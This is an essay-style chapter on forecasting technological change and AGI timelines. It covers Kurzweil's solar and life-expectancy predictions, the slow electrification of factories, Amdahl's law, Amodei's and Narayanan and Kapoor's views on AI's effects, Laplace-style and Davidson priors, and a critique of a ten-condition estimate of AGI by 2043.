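Climate change may not have contributed to the flood. In 2012, Geert Jan van Oldenborgh, Anne van Urk and Myles Allen studied the rainfall, concluded that the amount was not very unusual for the region, and found no sign that climate change had played a part. The flood did so much damage partly because companies had built on a flood plain, and partly because the operators of two large dams had let the reservoirs fill early in the season and then had to release water when the rivers were already high. Although the case is good evidence that a flood can interrupt the supply of a technology, it does little to show that warming has done so.

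### Kurzweil's solar forecast

*Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a scholarly chapter, criticizes Kurzweil and other "tech utopians" for neglecting the troubles of our time. Kurzweil did address climate, predicting that solar power would soon replace fossil fuels. In 2008 he said it would be able to meet all the world's energy needs within twenty years, or by 2028. In 2016 he told an interviewer that solar panels already supplied 2 per cent of the world's energy and that their output was doubling every two years. Six more doublings, he said, would take them to 100 per cent in twelve years, which is also 2028.

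Neither forecast has a realistic chance of coming true. In 2025 solar panels generated about 9 per cent of the world's electricity. That was only about 2 per cent of all energy, because people still use most of their energy in other forms, such as petrol and heating gas. The share rises to perhaps 4 per cent if one counts the fuel that power stations would otherwise have burned. Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Sustainability*, estimate that fossil fuels still supply about 80 per cent of the power that machines use, which leaves a fifth for solar, wind, hydroelectric and nuclear power together. To meet Kurzweil's date, solar output would have to grow about fiftyfold in three years.

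On his 2016 schedule, solar should have supplied about 45 per cent of the world's energy by 2025, roughly twenty times the real figure. Most of the error was in his starting point. In 2016 solar panels supplied about 1.3 per cent of the world's electricity but only about 0.3 per cent of its energy, so he began with a number nearly seven times too high. The rest came from the growth rate, because output has since doubled about every three years instead of every two. If output kept doubling at that pace and total demand stayed flat, solar would meet all energy needs in the early 2040s. Growth will probably slow before then, because the last energy uses to switch to solar, such as heating homes in northern winters and fuelling aircraft, are the hardest.

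Official forecasters, by contrast, underestimated the growth of solar power. In 2010 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, published a central scenario with 180 gigawatts of solar panels worldwide by 2024. Actual capacity passed that figure in early 2015 and was more than ten times as high by 2024. Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026) quotes the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, as saying that solar deployment has grown seven times faster than people expected a decade ago.

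The agency points out that its scenarios show where existing policies would lead and are not forecasts, but for years they showed sales of new panels levelling off while actual sales kept climbing. Kurzweil was right that solar would grow exponentially, and his forecast would have been useful to anyone planning a power grid in 2010, provided they checked his starting figure.

### Delays and accelerations so far

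Climate change has already sped up progress in some technologies, because governments that wanted to cut emissions paid for them. Japan and Germany subsidized solar panels when they were still expensive, and manufacturers learned to make them cheaply as sales grew. According to Gulf News, solar and wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand.

There is much less evidence that warming has slowed any technology down. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene stopped production at the quartz mines of Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supply most of the very pure quartz needed to make silicon for chips. World Weather Attribution estimated that climate change had made the storm's rainfall about 10 per cent heavier. But the mines began working again within weeks, and no serious chip shortage followed. The Thai flood did cause a long shortage, but researchers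 could not link the flood to climate change.

More warming could produce a drought or flood that disrupts the supply of advanced chips. WAM's *WMO State of Climate 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026) reports that the first nine months of 2026 were about 1.47 °C warmer than pre-industrial times, and that a very strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, will bring more extreme weather into 2027. The most advanced chips come from a few factories in Taiwan, which need large amounts of clean water. During a drought there in 2021, chipmakers brought in water by lorry and kept production going. If a drought or flood closed those factories for a year, AI developers would probably lose more time than they would from a gradual 20 per cent loss of world output.

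## Why do new technologies take so long to change how people live?

Even when slumps, shortages and floods don't stop a technology, it can take decades to change how people live. Inventors had a working light bulb by 1879. Twenty years later, only 3 per cent of American homes, and 8 per cent of those in cities, had electric light, as David (1990) notes in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. A family could use the bulbs only if a power line ran past the house and they could afford the wiring and the electricity.

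A working technology usually spreads through an economy and into daily life in several steps, a process economists call diffusion. A new machine often needs other equipment, as electric cars need chargers. Employers have to reorganize work around it, and workers have to learn to use it. If it could injure people, regulators have to approve it and the public has to trust it. Its price has to fall far enough for ordinary buyers to afford it. These steps can overlap, but one missing step can hold up the rest. Vaccination against measles began in 1963 and costs very little, yet measles killed roughly 100,000 people in 2023, most of them young children. Some lived where health services didn't reach, and others had parents who distrusted the vaccine.

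A new technology can spread quickly when most of the necessary steps are already complete. By 2013, six years after the first iPhone went on sale, more than half of American adults owned a smartphone. Mobile networks already covered the country, people were used to replacing their phones every few years, and nobody had to redesign a workplace first.

### How American factories went electric

Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that meant moving materials back and forth across the building.

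Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. At first most of them replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could use power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor went on as before. Later, engineers divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. Finally they gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive.

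The largest gains came from unit drive. Buildings no longer had to support heavy shafts, so companies could put up light, single-storey ones and place the machines in the order the work passed through them. They could also alter one department without shutting down the others. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) traces how this affected output. Motors supplied less than 5 per cent of factory power in 1899, just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year. In the 1920s it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing.

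Factory owners had mostly good reasons to delay switching from steam to electricity. Their steam-driven factories still worked and were already paid for, and the savings from electricity seldom justified tearing them down. Electricity from power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914, when utilities built large regional networks. Utilities couldn't do this until political changes had freed them from regulation by individual towns. People also had to learn how to design the new factories. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David's explanation that engineers had to work out the details in many kinds of plants and places, which gradually produced a group of architects and electrical engineers who knew the method.

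The boom had other causes besides electricity. After 1920, real industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier, mainly because the war and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe. This gave employers a strong reason to get more from each worker. American high schools were also producing many young people who could follow written instructions and keep learning new routines. A country that starts late can copy the equipment quickly without getting the same benefit from it. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones, but its manufacturing productivity rose by only 1.9 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937.

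David used this history to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s. Computers then made up about as large a share of business equipment as electric motors had of factory power in 1900, so it was too early to be disappointed. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, and Pethokoukis thinks the comparison made David look prescient. However, the computer boom lasted only about ten years. David and Wright had warned in 1999 that no one could predict from the history of the dynamo how computers would spread, or even whether productivity would surge.

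### How one slow stage limits the gain

Suppose a process takes ten days, five for work that AI can do and five for work that it cannot. If AI makes its half infinitely fast, the process still takes five days, so the whole is only twice as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share s of the original time by a factor of k, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k).

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a whole process becomes when only part of it is sped up. Even if AI did its part instantly, that part would have to account for 90 per cent of the original time to make the whole process ten times as fast, and 99 per cent to make it a hundred times as fast.

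A new drug might take twelve years to reach patients, with four spent finding the molecule and eight on animal tests, human trials and official review. If AI found the molecule instantly, the drug would still take eight years, so the whole process would be only 1.5 times as fast.

The calculation gives the wait for one drug, not the number of drugs that arrive each year. Laboratories can develop many drugs at once if they have enough money, staff and trial volunteers. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. If AI chose better candidates and half succeeded, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs, although each would still take eight years.

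The share of work that a new technology doesn't speed up can also shrink when an organization changes how it works. A factory owner who attached an electric motor to an old drive shaft improved only one stage of production and got the small gain that the formula predicts. Later owners got a large gain by changing the building and the order of the work. So the formula is a good guide to what AI can do for an organization as it is now, but not to what the organization might achieve after twenty years of reorganizing.

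### A year of life for every year lived

Lifespan is a good test of whether technology is transforming human life. Governments have long measured it, almost everyone cares about it, and enough time has passed to check Kurzweil's 2001 forecast that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He based the forecast on gains that had grown from a few days a year in the eighteenth century to a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth and almost half a year every year in 2001, though he rounded the last figure generously.

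Life expectancy in the longest-lived countries doesn't show that acceleration. *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy* reports that Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel tracked women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest at each date, and found that it rose at a steady rate of about three months a year from 1840 to 2000.

The next table uses figures from *Global, regional, and national disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) for 333 diseases and injuries*. The most developed countries are those that rank highest on an index of income, schooling and low birth rates.

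| Life expectancy at birth | 1990 | 2006 | 2016 | Gain per year, 1990–2006 | Gain per year, 2006–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, most developed countries | 79.2 | 82.1 | 83.4 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Men, most developed countries | 72.3 | 76.3 | 78.1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Women, world | 67.6 | 71.4 | 75.3 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Men, world | 62.7 | 66.4 | 69.8 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

In the most developed countries, which get new treatments first, life expectancy rose more slowly in the decade when Kurzweil expected it to start rising by more than a year every year. Women there gained 1.24 years of life expectancy between 2006 and 2016, but only 0.88 years of healthy life. Worldwide, life expectancy rose faster as poorer countries caught up, so the spread of existing medicine lengthened lives more in those years than new inventions did.

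The COVID-19 pandemic then interrupted progress. By 2023, life expectancy in high-income countries was 83.7 years for women and 78.5 for men, according to *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries*. The two studies group countries differently, so their figures are not exactly comparable, but life expectancy in rich countries had clearly risen very little in seven years.

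Kurzweil's forecast was also wrong about remaining life expectancy, the measure he had in mind. Americans aged 65 in 2011 could expect to live about 19 more years. Ten years later, those still alive at 75 could expect about 12 more, whereas his forecast implied at least 19.

By a rough calculation, medicine would have had to improve about five times as fast as it was improving around 2001, and keep doing so, for him to be right. An adult's risk of dying within a year doubles with about every eight years of age. If doctors halved the death rate at every age, a 70-year-old would have the risk that a 62-year-old has now, and people would live about eight years longer. For someone's risk to stop rising as they age, death rates would have to halve every eight years, or fall by about 8 per cent a year. In rich countries around 2001, life expectancy was typically rising by 0.2 years per year, which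 corresponds to a fall in death rates of less than 2 per cent a year.

In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil cites an estimate by the nanomedicine researcher Robert Freitas that eliminating half of all medically preventable conditions would extend life expectancy by 150 years. By the calculation above, preventing half of all deaths at every age would add about eight years. Freitas's figure makes sense only if the eliminated conditions include ageing.

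Kurzweil also expected society to feel the full effects of the genetic revolution by 2020. Biologists developed the gene-editing method CRISPR in 2012, but regulators did not approve the first treatment based on it until late 2023. The treatment, for two inherited blood disorders, costs about $2 million per patient in the United States and requires chemotherapy and several weeks in hospital. It can be life-changing for the people who receive it, but after eleven years of very fast science, CRISPR had not yet affected most people's health.

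### Is there a limit to human life expectancy?

In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues published *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*. They studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, as well as in Hong Kong and the United States. They defined radical life extension as a gain in life expectancy of 0.3 years per year, less than a third of what Kurzweil had predicted. Most of these places had fallen below even that rate, and overall progress had slowed since 1990. According to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, the researchers think no more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100.

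Gains in life expectancy have slowed partly because medicine and public health already prevent many early deaths. Saving a newborn adds about eighty years to one life, while curing an 88-year-old of cancer may add only a few, because heart disease, dementia or an infection is likely to follow. As more people survive to old age, each further year of life expectancy requires progress against several diseases at once. Curing one disease therefore raises life expectancy by less than its share of deaths suggests, much as speeding up one stage of a process speeds up the whole process by less.

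Olshansky and colleagues make an exception to their limit on life expectancy in case someone finds a way to slow ageing itself. William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing at Harvard, thinks this exception is more important than the limit. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), he agrees that medicine did not slow ageing between 1990 and 2019, but points out that nobody had yet put a treatment designed to do so into practice. Worms, flies and mice live longer on 20 to 30 per cent fewer calories, and get age-related diseases later. We cannot tell from past death rates whether a drug could do the same for people.

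Mair says a definitive answer on calorie restriction would require following hundreds of people through their whole lives. Measuring signs of a person's biological age takes much less time, but researchers have to show that a treatment that improves those signs also makes people live longer.

People who predicted limits have also made mistakes. *Future life expectancy in 35 industrialised countries* reports that South Korean women had gained 3.7 years of life expectancy per decade since 1985. It gave them a 57 per cent chance of a life expectancy above 90 by 2030, a level that some researchers had considered virtually unattainable at the start of the century. That projection now looks too optimistic, because their life expectancy was about 86.6 in 2024 and would have to rise by more than half a year every year to reach 90 by 2030. Even if they fall short, they have gained more than many experts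 thought possible, without any treatment for ageing.

### Did daily life change more before 1960?

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the most important changes in daily life could happen only once. In 1870 an ordinary American home had no electricity, telephone or running water, and people carried in their water and fuel. By 1940 most city homes had the same basic utility connections as homes today. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet airliner by 1958, and airliners have hardly become faster since. Gordon thinks progress after 1970 was mostly in entertainment, communication and information. He estimates that total factor productivity has grown since 1970 at about a third of its rate between 1920 and 1970.

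To make the point, Gordon once asked readers to choose between two options. The first was to keep everything invented up to 2002, including running water and indoor toilets, but nothing invented since. The second was to have later inventions too, such as smartphones, but give up running water and indoor toilets. Most people would choose the first.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) makes the same case in *Singular Simplicity* by comparing his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, most vaccines and the first computers, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen computers improve, and although men had walked on the Moon, little had come of it.

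American life expectancy rose from about 47 years in 1900 to 70 in 1960, a gain of 23 years. In the next 63 years it rose by less than nine.

But the comparison depends on how one measures progress. American infant mortality fell by nearly 80 per cent between 1960 and 2023, from 26 deaths per thousand births to fewer than six. Child mortality fell by about the same proportion during the grandmother's life. The later fall saved about 20 babies in every thousand, whereas an earlier fall of 80 per cent, from 130 to 26, would have saved 104. Doctors may therefore have made as much technical progress in the second period while changing far fewer lives, because there were fewer deaths left to prevent.

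Nordmann also overstated his case. He wrote that deaths from cancer and stroke continued "practically unabated", but by 2008 the age-adjusted American death rate from stroke had more than halved since 1970, and the cancer rate had been falling since the early 1990s. One of his readers replied with a long list of things that had become common since about 1957, including pacemakers, satellite navigation and cheap air travel, though such lists, like the lists of milestones that Kurzweil and Modis used, depend heavily on who draws them up.

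In 2002 people could send a computer two bits a minute directly from the brain, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Sending each bit took so much concentration that Nordmann ridiculed enthusiasts who extended this trend and expected communication as fast as speech by 2020. In 2023 two American teams reported brain implants that let paralysed patients communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The implants detected attempts to speak, so the patients no longer had to concentrate on single letters. The enthusiasts expected the technology too early, but they were less foolish than Nordmann thought. Still, only a small number of people in research trials have such implants, and daily life hasn't changed for everyone else.

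### Technologies that bring new problems

In Gizmodo's *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen*, the journalist and science-fiction writer Annalee Newitz argues that a technology can solve one problem and create others. Newitz describes penicillin as a technology on the scale of the singularity. It cured infections that had killed people for centuries, but bacteria then evolved resistance to it. People in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries expected industry to bring an age of leisure, but when Friedrich Engels visited Manchester in the 1840s, he found factory workers living amid pollution and disease.

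Newitz goes too far in claiming that penicillin eventually left us "just as vulnerable to disease". Resistant bacteria directly caused about 1.3 million deaths in 2019, but antibiotics still cure most of the infections that doctors use them for, and people live much longer than they did before penicillin. Resistance was also partly expected, since Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of it in 1945.

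Kurzweil accepts part of Newitz's argument, writing that each wave of technology will solve problems left by earlier ones and also introduce new dangers. The two disagree about how quickly the solutions will come. If a new problem, such as antibiotic resistance, requires new laws or different habits to solve, people may have to live with it for decades, even if the next invention is already in the laboratory.

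### A century of medicine in ten years

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagined "powerful AI" that is more capable than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and runs as millions of copies. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes his central forecast, that such AI would let biologists achieve in five to ten years what would otherwise take them 50 to 100. He expected it to prevent or cure most infectious and inherited diseases and eliminate most cancers.

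Shimabukuro (2026) points out that Amodei allows for delays that greater intelligence cannot remove, including those from animal experiments, hardware design and clinical trials. For this reason, Amodei is very sceptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, although he is open to the idea that it could achieve 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years.

He has good reason to think trials could become shorter. Many take years because the drugs help only a little, so researchers need thousands of patients to tell the effect from chance. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect's size, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. A large effect helped make the COVID-19 vaccine trials quick, but with a slow disease such as Alzheimer's, researchers still have to wait until some untreated patients become ill.

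Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to cover even technologies as important as electricity and the internet, to which they compare AI. They distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, building useful products, people adopting those products, and the slower changes in organizations and laws that let a whole economy benefit. They expect the last stage to take decades, especially where mistakes can kill. One of their examples is a program that American hospitals bought to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases when hospitals used it.

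The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Amodei mostly forecasts how fast researchers will make discoveries once powerful AI exists, while Narayanan and Kapoor forecast how fast everyone else will use them. Both could be right. Laboratories would then have a cure for many cancers within ten years of powerful AI, but most patients would wait much longer to receive it. They disagree mainly over whether AI can also speed up the later stages by running trials, training staff and preparing evidence for regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor think that those stages are slow because people need time to learn what is safe in practice, and that better AI does not remove that need.

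Amodei's forecast about lifespan is the weakest part of his essay. According to AI for Less Suffering, he reasons that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 years to 75, so doubling it again to 150 would be "on trend". The first doubling came largely from preventing deaths in childhood and early adulthood, which medicine cannot do twice. At the recent rate of about 0.2 years per year, another century of progress would add only 20 years, bringing life expectancy in rich countries to about 100. To reach 150, doctors would have to cut death rates at every age to about one four-hundredth of their present level. In practice, they would have to stop or reverse ageing, and neither the trend nor a faster version of it shows that they can.

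It is too early to check Amodei's forecast. His five to ten years begin when powerful AI arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026 or much later. Even if it arrived in 2026, the cures would not be due before the 2030s.

### AI at work in 2026

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on answers to the same Census Bureau question, according to *Preparing Workers for an Uncertain AI Future*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August 2026. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50 per cent in early 2031, a little over eight years after ChatGPT appeared. Electric motors took about 36 years from their first use in a factory to supply half of factory power.

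That comparison overstates AI's spread, because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for one small task. The share of working time in which people use AI would be a better parallel to the share of factory power. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Both shares have probably risen since. Still, AI is spreading faster than electricity did, partly because it runs on computers and phones that people already own. Many firms may have added AI without reorganising their work around it, much as the Taftville mill connected a new motor to its old shaft.

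Programming is a good place to look for larger effects, because programmers took up AI early and nobody needs a clinical trial to release an app. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

The formula for slow stages gives a rough explanation. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast but releases only 1.3 times as frequent, coding must previously have taken a little over a third of the time needed for a release. The rest would be work such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved. This is only an illustration, because the 2.8 comes from the largest increase in coding activity, 180 per cent, and more activity does not always mean faster progress. Some of the extra code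 may also have gone into making each release bigger or better.

Downloads did not rise to match the extra releases. AI can help a programmer write another app in an afternoon, but people still have to find it, trust it and prefer it to the one they already use.

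## How much should a forecast allow for past failure and future disruption?

Most long-range forecasts of technology have failed, and slumps, wars and shortages have delayed some technologies. A forecaster has to decide how much these facts should lower a probability. The oldest method of allowing for past failure comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far.

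Laplace assumed that the event has the same chance every day, and that before the first day every value of that chance was equally likely. After n sunrises in a row, the chance of another is then (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). The same formula works for a run of failures. Researchers founded AI as a field in 1956 and have gone seventy years without building AGI, so the chance of another year without it is 71/72. The chance of twenty more such years is

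71/72 × 72/73 × … × 90/91,

where everything cancels except 71/91, or 78 per cent. That leaves a 22 per cent chance of AGI within the next twenty years.

Counting months instead of years also gives 22 per cent. But applied before any failures, the rule gives an absurdly high chance of success, 50 per cent in the first year of work and 91 per cent within ten years, when even Simon allowed twenty years in 1965.

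### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, keeps Laplace's method but starts from a lower chance. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, for no more money. As the research group Epoch AI explains in a guide to his report, the model treats each calendar year as an attempt with a fixed but unknown chance of success. If the chance in the first year is 1/N, and n years have failed, the chance of success in the next m years is

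m ÷ (N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson thinks N should be between 100 and 1,000. His central choice is 300, which amounts to believing in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within about three centuries.

The next table applies his formula to the twenty years from 2026. The starting dates are the founding of the field, the early Industrial Revolution, and 2000, when, by one estimate, computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable.

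| Chance in the first year | Counting from 1800 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 8% | 22% | 43% |
| 1/100 | 6% | 11% | 14% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

The starting date matters a great deal under Laplace's rule but very little under Davidson's. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from seventy years of failure. With N at 300, those years lower the chance of success in any one year from 1/300 to 1/370, a drop of about a fifth. Davidson therefore concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. Anyone who gives that outcome a very low probability must have expected, before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

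Each year of research builds on the last, so research isn't really a series of identical attempts. Davidson tested models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. These models gave much lower chances in the early decades, but after that their estimates were within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

Counting years also leaves out how many people are working on the problem. Davidson prefers to measure effort in 1 per cent increases in the total amount of AI research ever done. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 per cent a year, while American research as a whole had grown by about 4 per cent. On this measure, a year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years, so the past seventy years count as 174 and the next twenty as 50. With N at 300, the chance of AGI within twenty years rises from 5 per cent to between 9 and 10 per cent.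 Under Laplace's rule it stays at 22 per cent, because the past and future periods lengthen in the same proportion.

If each researcher's year of work counts as a separate attempt, Laplace's rule gives a far higher chance of AGI by 2036, 71 per cent, because most of the attempts in a fast-growing field are recent or still to come. Davidson prefers to define attempts as percentage increases in research, partly because Bloom and colleagues found that ideas get harder to find as a field advances.

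He also tried counting increases in the computing used for the largest training run. He guessed that such a run would cost $100 million by 2036 on a cautious view and $100 billion on an aggressive one. OpenAI passed the cautious figure with GPT-4, released in 2023. Combining all three measures, and allowing a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8 per cent, and found anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible.

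### Which past cases count?

Davidson chose N by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do. Such a group of past cases is called a reference class, and the choice of class affects the answer more than the arithmetic does.

The class he trusted most was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. He listed eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because he had picked successes, he assumed only a 25 per cent chance of success within a century, which gives a first-year chance of 1/300 and a 5 per cent chance of AGI over the next twenty years. A more optimistic reading gives 1/50 and 14 per cent. Famous mathematical conjectures are better documented but less like AGI. Mathematicians solve about one in 170 a year, which implies an 8 per cent chance of AGI over the same twenty years. Technologies that transformed work and society are so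 rare that he put the first-year chance at no more than 1/130, which implies at most 9 per cent over that period.

None of these classes is the correct one. A sceptic can compare AGI with commercial fusion power, which physicists have pursued since the 1950s without success, while an optimist can compare it with powered flight, which succeeded after many failures. Both histories contain failures, so we can't choose between the comparisons from the failures alone.

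Failed forecasts are an especially poor guide to the date of an event that can happen only once. In December 1903 Samuel Langley's aeroplane crashed into the Potomac River, and nine days later the Wright brothers flew. Anyone who judged flight by its record in the days between would have seen only failures, and the record would have looked the same if flight had still been a century away.

Suppose one person thinks AGI will arrive in 2030 and another thinks 2130. Both expect no AGI in 2026, so its absence that year gives us no reason to prefer either date. The absence of AGI counts only against dates that have already passed.

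If people keep using one method to predict AGI, such as working from the price of computing, and keep being wrong, that is a good reason to distrust the next prediction made the same way. It is a much weaker reason to think that AGI is far off.

### Ten conditions for cheap AGI by 2043

A forecaster can also list the steps that have to happen and estimate the chance of each. Open Philanthropy invited such arguments in an essay contest on whether AGI would arrive by 2043. The judges put the probability between about 10 and 45 per cent. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated it at 0.4 per cent.

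The forecast's standard is high. AI must be able to do nearly all valuable human work for $25 an hour or less and already be in use on a large scale. An AI system more intelligent than any person would not count if it cost thousands of dollars an hour to run. Each probability in the table is conditional on the success of the earlier steps.

| Condition | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
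| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Companies build enough chip factories and power stations | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI systems do not cause or advise a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
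| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The first five conditions, which concern technology and cost, would alone reduce the probability to about 1.1 per cent. The last five, which cover war, pandemic, depression and deliberate slowing by people or AI systems, would alone reduce it to 38 per cent. Measured by how many times the probability halves, technology and cost account for 82 per cent of the total reduction. War, pandemic and depression account for 9 per cent, and deliberate slowing for about 8 per cent.

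The cost of running the AI accounts for a third of the reduction. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. They cite an experiment in which imitating one biological neuron took an artificial network of about 1,000 units, and they argue that neurons compute even when they do not fire. At 2023 prices, that much computing would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. They expect chips to become 10 to 100 times cheaper per operation, so AGI would also have to use far less computing than the brain.

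But nobody knows how much computing the brain does. Davidson uses his colleague Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is at least 100,000 times lower. A single leading chip from 2023 could do that for about $2.50 an hour. If Carlsmith's figure is right and AGI needs about as much computing as the brain, the cost condition is nearly certain to be met and the final answer rises to about 2.5 per cent.

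### Is multiplying ten probabilities fair?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They defend the method by arguing that people tend to overlook how quickly the odds fall when many requirements must all be met, which is the conjunction error again.

Small amounts of excess caution also compound. If ten steps each have a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 90 per cent. A forecaster who dislikes sounding certain and writes 90 per cent for each gets 35 per cent. Halving the gap between each probability in the table and 100 per cent, so that 60 per cent becomes 80 and 16 becomes 58, raises the result from 0.4 per cent to 12. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise against extreme confidence in any single step, but multiplying their estimates leaves them 99.6 per cent confident that the event will not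 happen. They reply that a result above 10 per cent requires probabilities that seem unreasonably high, but few people know enough about algorithms or cost to say that 80 per cent for the first or 58 per cent for the second is unreasonable.

Multiplying the overall probabilities of steps that tend to succeed together understates the chance that all of them succeed. If five steps each have an even chance and are independent, the chance that all succeed is 3 per cent. Now suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each step independently has a 90 per cent chance if progress is fast and a 10 per cent chance if it is slow. Each step still has an even chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed is 30 per cent. Once the first step has succeeded, progress is probably fast, so the later steps are more likely to succeed.

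Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they took this into account by assuming that a world close to AGI would build factories and power stations much faster than ours does. Otherwise, they say, their figure would have been lower than 46 per cent. They also argue that being close to AGI makes some disruptions more likely, because a country that sees a rival near AGI has a stronger reason to attack, and frightened voters have a stronger reason to demand regulation. Their reply is sound in principle, but it is hard to imagine a world in which five unprecedented things have already happened and then estimate the probability of a sixth.

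Critics can also object that a chain leaves out alternative routes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that most of their steps are general enough to cover any route. The second step, for example, allows for training in simulations, learning from recordings of people at work, or many copies of an AI system pooling their experience. They do assume that AGI will run on ordinary transistors, and they give a replacement technology less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving in time. That estimate seems reasonable, since some of the transistor improvements they list took twenty years or more to go from prototype to mass production.

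The condition on robots is easier to dispute. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tell readers who think robots are unnecessary to enter 100 per cent for it, which raises the result to 0.7 per cent. Good's intelligence explosion would need even less, because machines that design better machines do not have to be cheap, have bodies or do a tenth of the world's work. If we drop the conditions on cost, robots and mass production, the same figures give 9 per cent. This number is more relevant to a forecast of the singularity, although it covers only the invention of the first such machines and not how quickly they would improve.

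### The steps so far

Three years later, some of the conditions look easier to meet. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put Nvidia's revenue from data-centre chips at about $4 billion a quarter and called its growth of 50 per cent a year "blistering". At that rate, it would have reached about $17 billion a quarter by mid-2026. The actual figure was $89 billion, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026). Higher prices explain part of the difference, so the number of chips grew less than the revenue. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubted that a company could raise $100 billion or $1 trillion for AGI before the technology was proven. In 2026 the four largest spenders planned to invest an average of about $180 billion each. A probability of 46 per cent for chips and power now looks too low, unless AGI turns out to need enormous amounts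 of both.

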